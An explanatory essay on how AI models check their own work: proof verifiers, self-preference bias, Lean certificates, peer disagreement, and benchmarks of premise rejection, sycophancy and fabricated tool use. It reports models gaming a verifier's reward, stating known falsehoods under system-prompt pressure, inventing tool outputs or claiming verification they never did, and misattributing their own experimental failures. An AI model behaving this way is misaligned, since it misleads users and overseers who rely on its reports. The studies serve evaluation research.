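Checking a written mathematical proof is harder than checking a sudoku, because one unjustified step in the middle of a page can make the proof fail. In late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The team started with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team then trained a second model, the *verifier*, to list a proof's faults and predict its mark.

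A verifier could give a bad proof the right mark, cite faults that didn't exist, and still earn full reward. To prevent this, the team trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the mark. When the verifier's reward included this judgment, the meta-verifier's average score for its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before.

The proof-writing model had the weakness that Huang and colleagues had described two years earlier. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. It could fix faults that the verifier pointed out, so its main difficulty was finding them.

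The team therefore rewarded the model for marking its proofs honestly as well as for writing good ones. The proof's mark counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. The self-assessment lost reward in proportion to the gap between the model's mark and the verifier's, and it also had to pass the meta-verifier's check. If it passes that check fully, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
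|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model gets the highest reward for a given proof when it grades that proof accurately. It gets an even higher reward if it fixes the faults it finds before submitting the proof.

This reward doesn't teach calibration, however. Suppose the model gives a proof a 70% chance of being perfect and a 30% chance of being fatally flawed. Marking it 1 earns an average of 0.7 of the self-assessment reward, while marking it 0.5 always earns 0.5, so the model does best to write 1. With a squared penalty, as in the Brier score, a mark of 0.5 would earn 0.75 and be the better choice. A self-awarded 1 from this model therefore indicates that the proof is probably right, but it could reflect 55% confidence or 99%.

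To get a finer measure, Shao and colleagues had the model review each proof many times. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and used the reviews to write better versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the best proofs. The model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 reviews. When the model hadn't fully solved a problem, it had usually identified real faults in its own work.

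Here a model's judgment of its own proofs agreed with an outside judgment, although the three competitions had only 24 problems in total. Another experiment is less convincing because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring. On 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, the proofs that the model rated highest scored better than its average proof. But the proof-writing model had started as a copy of a verifier and learned from its marks, so the model and the scoring verifier probably overlook some of the same errors.

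That overlap also limits what 64 reviews by one model can show. If each review has an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, at least one of the 64 will catch it 99.9% of the time. But all 64 may miss a flaw that rests on something the model wrongly treats as a theorem.

Even so, the title of the 2023 paper no longer describes the best models. Huang and colleagues tested models that had only been asked to review their work. The DeepSeek model also answered without outside feedback, but it had received a lot of that feedback in training, starting with the mathematicians' marks. That method would not help a model check a date of birth it had never learned.

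### Blind spots and favouritism

Some models correct a mistake in a user's message but miss the same mistake in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by inserting identical errors in both places. Fourteen open-weight models without special training in reasoning had an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%, the share of errors they could correct for the user but left uncorrected in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spots by 89.3%. The models evidently could correct these errors but didn't start checking for them.

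Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work at length before answering, often write "Wait" without prompting. That probably helps them, but the experiment can't show by how much. Every test case contained an error, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything would look like a complete success. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, most first answers were right, and doubting them did more harm than good.

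A model may also detect faults in its answer but still rate the answer too highly. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common rating was 10. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more advanced models favoured their own output no less than other models did, and sometimes more.

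Other tests have found very little favouritism. A self-recognition test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 found an effect of 0.1 points out of 10. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained personalities rate the same stories. The models favoured stories from their own personality or model family only slightly.

The research group Epoch AI found a clearer preference when it tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. This could be favouritism, but a model could also choose its own worse piece without recognising it. For example, a model that thinks cluttered charts are good will draw one and then approve of it. Hiding the author's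 name would prevent only the favouritism.

A small favouritism score therefore doesn't show that a model can review its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures accurately but presented them as a key finding about what the models could do, without identifying its own set-up as a possible cause. A reviewer who hadn't designed the experiment might have asked about the blank answers first.

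### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof checker gives a model much stronger feedback than another review. In Lean, the most widely used proof checker, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps, so an argument with a gap fails even if it is persuasive.

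In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed more than fifteen years earlier. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean also accepted the final version.

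The theorem is about polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's *influence* is how much that number changes, on average, when the bit flips. If the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, then some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however long the string is. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer queries to the input than an ordinary computer needs.

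In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. He had reason to be careful, since an attempted solution he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

His two reasons concern different errors. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but it can't verify that this statement is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because nothing in the file records what Aaronson and Ambainis meant.

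A small change in the statement can make it much easier to prove. The conjecture says that there are positive numbers *c* and *k* such that every polynomial has a bit with influence of at least *c*(*v*/*d*)^*k*. Suppose a model accidentally wrote that for every polynomial there are such numbers *c* and *k*. This version is easy to prove, because any polynomial whose value varies at all has a bit with some influence, and *c* can be as small as that polynomial requires. Lean would correctly accept the short proof, but the result would have no implications for quantum computers.

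Definitions need checking too. PSI's explanation first describes influence as the average change in the output when a bit is flipped, and later as the average *squared* change. If flipping a bit always changes the output by 0.5, its influence is 0.5 under the first definition and 0.25 under the second. The conjecture is either true under both definitions or false under both, but the exponent in the result can differ. Anyone who wants to use the exponent must check which definition the Lean file uses.

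Other loopholes are easier to close. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`, which produces only a warning, or can add an axiom that assumes the hard part. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`.

Mistaken formal statements are a particular danger when a model writes both the statement and the proof, because the mistaken ones are often easier to prove. Suppose 95% of a model's formal statements match what the user meant, and the model proves 10% of those and 50% of the mistaken ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it proves 95 correct ones and 25 mistaken ones. Lean correctly accepts all 120 proofs, but only 79% of them prove what the user wanted.

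So someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question. In PSI's case, InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version, while Jim Halverson, who helped lead the project, also checked the proof. As another safeguard, a second person can write the statement in Lean independently and then prove in Lean that the first version implies the second. Two people are less likely to make the same translation mistake than one model is to make it twice.

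An account written for human readers provides a further check. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganised the argument into four main steps, linked each to earlier research and derived the conjecture from them, with weaker exponents than the original. They had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction that summer, so they were well placed to notice if the new proof addressed a different question. However, they used Anthropic's public models in the process.

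A proof can be formally checked before people understand it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the next day, notes that this proof and some of the others had Lean certificates, but that apparently almost no human had understood any of them yet. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, told him after a first look at the proof, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." Readers could rely on Lean for the steps of the certified proofs and concentrate on the statements, but someone still had to follow the whole argument for each of the other results.

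The difference grows with the length of the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had produced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can read that much code closely, but a specialist can read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually a tiny part of the file. A model that reports a machine-checked proof should therefore show the formal statement, explain it in plain language and say whether anyone else has compared the two.

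## When a model should disagree with a user or a source

A user may dispute a model's answer, or a web page may contradict it. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, called *peer disagreement*, in which two equally capable people consider the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

### Two friends and a restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five people splitting a restaurant bill after adding a 20% tip. Two friends work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each of them should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

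In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls this kind of view *conciliatory* and the opposing kind, which lets people mostly keep their original confidence, *steadfast*. He traces the dispute to a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, people judging how much a contrary opinion should count shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led them to their own. Without it, anyone could argue "It's $43 and she says $45, so she must have slipped," and a beginner could dismiss a roomful of experts the same way.

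Suppose the friends make mistakes independently, each is as likely as the other to land on a particular wrong sum, and the chance that both are wrong is small enough to ignore. If the first is right with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, the odds that the first is the one who is right are

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

If both are right 95% of the time, the odds are 19/19, or even. They are also even if both are right 99.9% of the time, so high confidence alone is not a reason to stand firm.

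Now suppose the first friend has also used a calculator, which makes that answer 99.9% reliable, while the other's stays at 95%. The odds in favor of the first friend's answer become 999 to 19, or about 53 to 1, so the first friend can still be 98% sure of $43. In Christensen's simpler example of a one-sided check, the friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Comparing the answer with the total would show that it is wrong, and the friend evidently hasn't done so.

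The philosophers Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey think a related case refutes Independence. One friend works out the bill on paper, checks it, then repeats it on a reliable calculator, and gets $43 every time. The other appears to have been just as careful but gets $45. Most people feel that the first friend should stay almost as confident as before, yet the only reason to doubt the other friend seems to be their answer. Christensen agrees that the first friend can stay confident, but for a different reason. Two people who both check that thoroughly almost never disagree, so something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, or only pretending to check. Each friend can rule out such explanations for themselves but not for the other, and could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill.

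Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person correctly estimates 20%, and an equally able friend mistakenly estimates 80%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%, regardless of who read the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that conciliation tells people only how to respond to the disagreement, and that the original evidence still gives the friend a further reason to lower their estimate.

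Richard Foley argues that a stranger's disagreement with someone can itself cancel the trust the stranger would otherwise deserve. Christensen compares the situation to two people with the same make of watch. If one person's watch shows 4:10 and the other's shows 4:20, the first person has as much reason to think their own watch is slow as to think the other is fast.

### When a user objects

The formula applies even though a model and a user are rarely peers. The table assumes that an answer from memory is right 70% of the time, that a checked answer is right 99% of the time, and that either the model or the user is right.

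| How the model got its answer | How the user got theirs | Probability that the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory | 50% |
| Memory | Check | 2% |
| Check | Memory | 98% |
| Check | Check | 50% |

If a user objects to an answer that the model hasn't checked, the model should usually check it with a tool if it has one. A check helps most when the model is 50% confident, because it then has no idea which answer to give. After a sound check, the model should normally keep its answer unless the user has checked too.

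The model often can't tell which row of the table applies. A user who writes "I ran your function on 2.5 and got 2" is describing a check, but one who writes "I'm pretty sure that's wrong" probably isn't. A user who asks "Are you sure?" hasn't proposed another answer, and the question is evidence against the model's answer only if users ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

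Christensen's friends each know by introspection that they were paying attention. A model has better evidence, because it can show the user the tool call and result in its conversation. If the user also ran the function on 2.5 and got a different result, comparing the two runs should reveal the cause, such as an older copy of the file.

### Wrong information in the question

Sometimes the user's first message already contains a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which the company also offers with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5, reports two tests of this situation in which the model had no tools.

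The first test used false factual premises. Each premise appeared in a direct question ("Does X exist?") and in an indirect one that assumed it was true ("How is X usually applied?"). A model scored only if it rejected the premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, followed by Mythos 5 and then the older Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A summary of an earlier system card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports scores of 80% for Mythos Preview and 76% for Opus 4.6.

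Anthropic considers it dishonest for a model to reject a premise when asked about it directly but go along with it when the user presupposes it. This may be too harsh, because a model asked "How is X usually applied?" may describe applications without ever considering whether X exists, as it would if asked "Does X exist?" This matters for a model with a search tool, which will look up whether X exists only if it considers the question.

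The test also rewards general scepticism, because every premise was false and a model that denied the existence of everything would have scored 100%. Opus 4.8 abstained more readily than the other models on Anthropic's closed-book questions, and that caution may explain some of its lead here. A matching set of questions about obscure things that do exist would show how much of the lead comes from caution.

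The second test used problems in mathematics and science, some at PhD level. The user proposed a wrong answer neutrally in one version and pressed the model to accept it in the other. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were essentially tied in both versions, ahead of all the Opus models.

The score here was the share of problems the model got right despite the user's suggestion, so it depends on both the model's skill and its resistance to the suggestion. Suppose one model solves 90% of the problems when the user suggests nothing and 81% when the user suggests a wrong answer, while a weaker model solves 60% and 57%. The stronger model scores higher even though it loses a tenth of its right answers and the weaker one loses only a twentieth. The published rankings therefore don't show which model yields least.

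In a third test, the model did have tools. The user asked for the exact command to run a program that the model had not seen in training, and quoted a teammate's example, which was subtly wrong. The best response was to check the example before relying on it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the program's documentation and then run the right command. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the teammate's command first and correct itself afterwards, so it scored lower. Running a command exposes a mistake only if it causes a visible failure, and by then the command may already have deleted or overwritten something.

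### Honesty under pressure

A model can also say something false without having been persuaded of it. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures how often this happens. According to Scale AI, each test item has a proposition, such as a claim about the US poverty rate in 2020, the true answer (11.4%), and a prompt designed to push the model into misstating it. The model also answers without that pressure, and the test compares the two answers. A model that says 9% both times passes, because MASK measures honesty rather than accuracy.

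Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, did worse on MASK than its recent predecessors. It stuck to its stated belief on 85% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the model's system card. The test had 904 prompts, so the six-point drop from Mythos 5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the drop to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it towards such claims. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but judged them "low-harm" and complied.

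So the lower score doesn't mean users can more easily talk Mythos 5.1 out of a right answer. In Anthropic's automated audit, where other models act as users in about 4,100 simulated investigations, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. A search tool wouldn't have improved its MASK score either, since it already had the facts right. But someone who reads its text about the pyramids can't see the system prompt and may take the claim as the model's own assessment.

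### When memory and a source conflict

Models also have to weigh their memory against the documents they retrieve. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested this with ClashEval, a set of over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, a document containing the answer, and sometimes altered that answer by a little or a lot. Models that had answered correctly without the document still adopted the altered answer over 60% of the time. They were more likely to adopt it when it was closer to the truth, and when they had given their first answer a low token probability.

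Both tendencies are sensible. A rough sense of what is possible rules out a dose a hundred times too high, just as it rules out a $450 share of a small bill. A dose that is 20% too high passes that check, so the model has to decide whether to trust the document or its memory. The restaurant formula gives a rough answer. If the model's memory is 95% reliable on such questions and the document is 90% reliable, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of memory, so the model should be 68% sure of its own figure. If the fact may have changed since training and the model's memory is only 60% reliable, it should be 14% sure and go with the document.

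A model that accepts every plausible figure it finds will replace some right answers with wrong ones, as Haiku 4.5 did when it searched for older facts. When a source disagrees with what it remembers, the model can tell the user, for example by writing "The leaflet gives 12 mg, but I would have expected 10, so please check with a pharmacist."

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the problem has continued since. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) cites 2025 work by Yukun Huang and colleagues, who found that models relied too heavily on the text they were given, even when it was inaccurate.

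### Does a tool result carry extra weight?

Bronder's own experiments examine a risk for agents that keep notes. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves the guess to its memory store. Four days later, a new session looks the customer up, and the store returns the guess as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp. The guess now looks like a fact from a database, although nobody has checked it. Christensen points out that a person who works out a bill and gets $43 learns nothing more about the bill by reflecting that they got $43. The stored note likewise only reports what the agent concluded earlier, but the new session may not recognise this.

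Bronder tested whether the form of a claim changes how readily Claude Opus 5 adopts it. In each conversation, the model had to give the colour code (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) assigned to an item with a meaningless name, or abstain. A message in the conversation gave a code for the item, which was wrong in most trials. The table shows how often Opus 5 answered with the wrong code, depending on where that code appeared.

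| | Earlier message from the assistant | Tool result | Text in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | – |
| Second study | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | – |
| Third study | – | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Bronder concludes that how the whole task presents a claim affects whether the model adopts it, and that the studies don't establish that tool results have authority of their own. In the first two studies, which seem to show such authority, the user had asked the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result was that record. In the third, the user announced two records in advance, one from the tool and one written directly into the message, and told the model to inspect both. Opus 5 then adopted the wrong code almost every time from either place. Because it adopted the code from plain text 100% of the time, the third study couldn't have shown a higher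 rate for tool results, and Bronder doesn't treat it as proof that the two are equal.

One version of the first study added extra fields to the tool result, including a label marking the record as "unchecked". The label appeared to backfire. Opus 5 still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, it gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields.

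This contrast is probably due to chance, given the small number of trials. The model couldn't have selectively rejected the correct records, because the conversation contained no information about which ones were correct. The trials are better combined. Opus 5 followed the plain record in 25 of 36 trials and the labelled one in 18 of 36, and abstained in the rest. If the label had any effect, it made the model more cautious about all the records, but a difference of seven trials could also be due to chance.

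Bronder lists several other limits. The studies used one model and one artificial task. The rate for tool results halved between the first study and the second, four days later, for unknown reasons. Most importantly, the model had no evidence that the codes were false, so following the record may have been competent. The required format also ruled out the best reply, which was a full sentence such as "The record gives AMBER, but nobody has verified it."

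In a separate run, Opus 5 also had a tool that looked up the true code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and always gave the right answer. Bronder doesn't attribute this result to the tool alone, because the run also changed the instructions and the wording of the option to abstain. The check was also free, always right and part of the task, which is rarely true of checks in ordinary use.

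### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. The model insisted that it was still 2024. It dismissed each of his attempts to prove otherwise and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

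Karpathy then noticed he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines he had given it and found they were real. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model wrote "Oh my god" and then "My internal clock was wrong."

Before the search, the model had broken the Independence principle by using its belief that the year was 2024 to judge evidence about the year. It treated every headline from 2025 as a trick, so no headline could have corrected that belief.

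In another of Christensen's examples, which fits even better, a volunteer in a drug trial may have taken a pill that damages algebraic reasoning without the volunteer noticing. The volunteer should trust their own algebra less, however clear it seems, although other people have no such reason to doubt theirs. Training has a similar effect on a model's sense of the date. If its training text contains nothing from 2025, the present will seem to be 2024 whether the model is used in 2024, 2025 or 2026. Its lack of any memory of 2025 is therefore no evidence that 2025 hasn't arrived.

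Even without a search tool, a model can work out that a user is probably right about the date. Developers usually release a model months after its training text ends, and people keep using it long after that. Suppose Gemini 3 still started with only a 20% chance that it was already 2025. If users are 50 times as likely to insist that it is 2025 when that is true as when it is still 2024, Karpathy's word alone should have raised that estimate to 93%. Gemini 3 could have accepted the date as likely without vouching for the news that came with it, by writing, "My training data doesn't cover 2025, but you're probably right about the date. I can't search here, so I can't confirm these headlines."

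Other users have reported similar problems. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the Gemini web app but the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A reply suggested that the web app's tools made the difference. Another user got the model to accept that he had information from 2025, but its explanation was that he was sending messages from the future to April 2024. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user described a coding agent that supplied links for its claims about current events. None of the links worked, while the Gemini web app gave several that did.

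These are anecdotes, and some of the models may have had outdated instructions about the date. But the anecdotes suggest that users can't tell from a model's name whether it can check the date, so the model needs to say when it can't.

### Giving way and holding out

Gemini 3 insisted on what it remembered when it had no way to check. That is harder to excuse when a model has a search tool. Suppose a model answers from memory that NATO has 31 members, and the user replies that Sweden has joined since. The model shouldn't repeat 31. It can search first, without apologising or accepting 32 on the user's word. If it finds NATO's current list, it can say "You're right, it's 32. I answered from memory the first time." If it finds only an article from summer 2023 that gives 31, it still has no evidence against the user, because the article predates the change the user described.

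The opposite error is to back down after a valid test. Suppose the user asked for 2.5 to round to 3, and the model has rewritten the rounding function, run it on 2.5 and got 3. The user then writes, "That's wrong, Python rounds 2.5 to 2." If the model apologises and goes back to the built-in `round`, it discards its test result because of a remark that is true but irrelevant. It should answer that Python's own function does return 2, which is why it wrote a different one, and that the new function returned 3 in the test.

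An hour later, the user writes that the function turns a refund of −2.50 into −2, and that the accounts need −3. This objection needs a different response, because the model's earlier check used only a positive price and so didn't cover refunds. "Halves going up" could mean towards the larger number, which gives −2, or away from zero, which gives −3, and running the function again can't show which the user meant. The user has now said which, so the model should change the function and test it on both 2.5 and −2.5.

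## Experiments in which the tool is missing or the work has failed

A model that keeps its answer because it claims to have run the function on 2.5 is right to do so only if it did run it. Researchers can test this by setting up sessions where they already know what the model could run or how the tests turned out. They take the tool away, or give the model a session in which the tests have already failed, and read what it tells the user. If the model had no tool and writes "I ran it and got 3", it has fabricated the check.

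### Nothing to run it on

For its Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic used 500 prompts that ask for something only a tool can do, such as running a program, opening a file or searching a database. The model has no tools and isn't told that it has any. In an honest reply, the model admits that it has no tools and may suggest what the user could run. A reply fails if the model makes up the output and leads the user to believe that a tool ran. Another 500 prompts mention an attachment or something else that isn't there. The table shows how often each model avoided inventing anything.

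| | Tool missing | Attachment or other reference missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |

On the tool prompts, Opus 4.8's lead is too large to be chance, but the two-point gaps between the other three could be. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's score to its tendency to attempt an answer rather than decline, which also helped it on closed-book questions. But when Anthropic asked for the exact command to run an unfamiliar program and gave it no way to look the command up, Mythos 5 said every time that it didn't know.

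When asked to run code without a tool for it, a model may be more likely to pretend it did, because it can often predict the output. If a short program adds 3 and 4, the model can work out the result and honestly write "I can't run code here, but this should print 7."

Anthropic built the tool set from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had invented output, and it warns that this lowers Opus 4.6's score relative to the others. Suppose two models each invent output on 500 of 5,000 prompts, with only 100 of those prompts in common. On a test made of the first model's 500 failures, the first model would score near 0% and the second would score 80%, although they are equally honest. Comparisons among the newer models are safer, but they still disadvantage a model that shares more of Opus 4.6's weaknesses. Because Anthropic chose the prompts for their difficulty, the scores probably also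 overstate how often these models invent output when a tool is missing.

A user who reads "I ran it" needs to know what share of such reports are invented (*f* in the theory section), which also depends on how often the tool is missing. Suppose Mythos 5 invents a run 13% of the time when it has no tool, and always runs the code and says so when it has one. If the tool is missing from 10 requests in 1,000, the model makes 990 true reports and about 1 false one, so *f* is about 0.1%. If the tool is missing from half of the requests, it makes 500 true reports and 65 false ones, and *f* is 11.5%. The same model's reports could therefore be trustworthy in a coding application, where the tool is usually present, and much less so in a plain chat window, where it is more often missing.

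### A search tool that doesn't work

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with broken tools in 2025. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge in its final message that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

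Sol can't have failed more than 100% of the time, so the ratio means that Astra's failure rate is at most about 10%. The ratio doesn't otherwise show how common the failure is.

This test is stricter than Anthropic's, since a model can fail it by not mentioning the search. That seems fair, because a user who has switched search on will reasonably assume that an answer without a caveat is based on a search.

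A second test uses coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they make deception more likely. It counts false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. Sol's rate was four times Astra's, so Astra's was at most 25%. OpenAI ran both tests without the developer prompt that discourages such deception in its own products, so users of those products should see less of it. Developers who build on the model with their own prompts may not have that protection.

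### Does training in reasoning make it worse?

Reports about OpenAI's o3, including one by the research group Transluce, had suggested that models trained to reason at length also make things up more often. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether this is true of tool use. They wrote requests covering 296 tools, each of which required a particular tool to answer. In one test the model had no tools, and the user asked for one by name, such as `get_restaurant_address`. In the other it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged the replies.

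Yin and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use tools by reinforcement learning. One version called tools directly, and another had to write out its reasoning first. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version. In one, they instructed it not to use any tool it hadn't been given. In the other, they trained it further on pairs of replies, so that it would prefer to admit when the tool was missing and to call it correctly when it was available.

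| | Failed: no tool | Failed: irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, with instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, trained on pairs | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is most closely associated with reasoning itself, because the two training runs differed only in the reasoning step. However, the reasoning version also learned the task much better, doubling its score while the other version's rose by about a quarter. A model that has learned more thoroughly to call tools may call them more often when it shouldn't, whatever the training method. Comparing the two versions at a point in training where their scores were equal would help settle this.

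Other results do support a link with reasoning. Training the same model on school mathematics, without tools, also raised both failure rates. Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 failed more often than the ordinary versions. But when Yin and colleagues turned on the "thinking" mode of two Qwen3 models, the failure rate in the no-tool test rose only slightly, from 4.1% to 5.4% for the smaller model (about 12 requests to 16) and from 5.1% to 8.8% for the larger one.

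The 100% figure for irrelevant tools is partly an artefact of the test's design. The test counts an attempt to use the calculator as a failure, although actually calling the wrong tool isn't a false claim. The instructions for reasoning models also told them to think and then "conduct function calling", which gave them little encouragement to decline. The no-tool test had no such instruction, so its rise from 34.8% to 90.2% is the stronger result.

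Yin and colleagues tried only two remedies on one small model, yet they describe the loss of ability that came with the second as unavoidable. Even after that remedy, the model scored 0.34 on tool tasks, well above the 0.22 it started with. Larger models have since improved both in general ability and in how they handle missing tools. OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and Astra did far better than Sol when the search tool was missing.

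### When the harness drops the call

In the tests described so far, the model had no suitable tool, but Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found fabricated tool use among agents whose tools worked. The agents used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but still asserted a result that only a tool could supply. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 42.5%.

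The table shows seven of the models, most of them now old. The last column covers only runs without a tool call. A language model judged those runs, and it found more cases than the fixed rule used for the middle column.

| | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, all runs | Fabricated, runs without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 97 of 126 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 131 of 190 |
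| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18% | 46 of 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11% | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | – |

The harness explains much of this. Its instructions were to write a tool request on a line beginning "Action" and the reply to the user on a line beginning "Final Answer". The model could write both at once, and if it did, the harness took the final answer and ended the session. For example, a model could request the weather in Mumbai and then give a temperature, which the user would receive even though the request never ran. This happened in 462 of the nine proprietary models' 469 runs without a tool call.

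The harness stopped the tool from running, and the model made up a temperature before any result could exist. A better harness would have interrupted the model after its request and supplied the real figure, which the model would probably have reported. The fault in the harness therefore explains why the invented temperature reached the user. The last column shows how much models differed under the same fault. In runs without a call, GPT-4.1-mini invented a result nearly every time, while GPT-4o-mini did so about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1-mini has the lower overall rate only because it usually called the tool.

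Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% with native function calling, where the harness answers each request before the model continues (see the first section). Fabrication in this sense requires a run without a tool call, so at most 6.5% of the runs with native function calling could have included it. With the original harness, the language-model judge put Qwen's fabrication rate at 26%.

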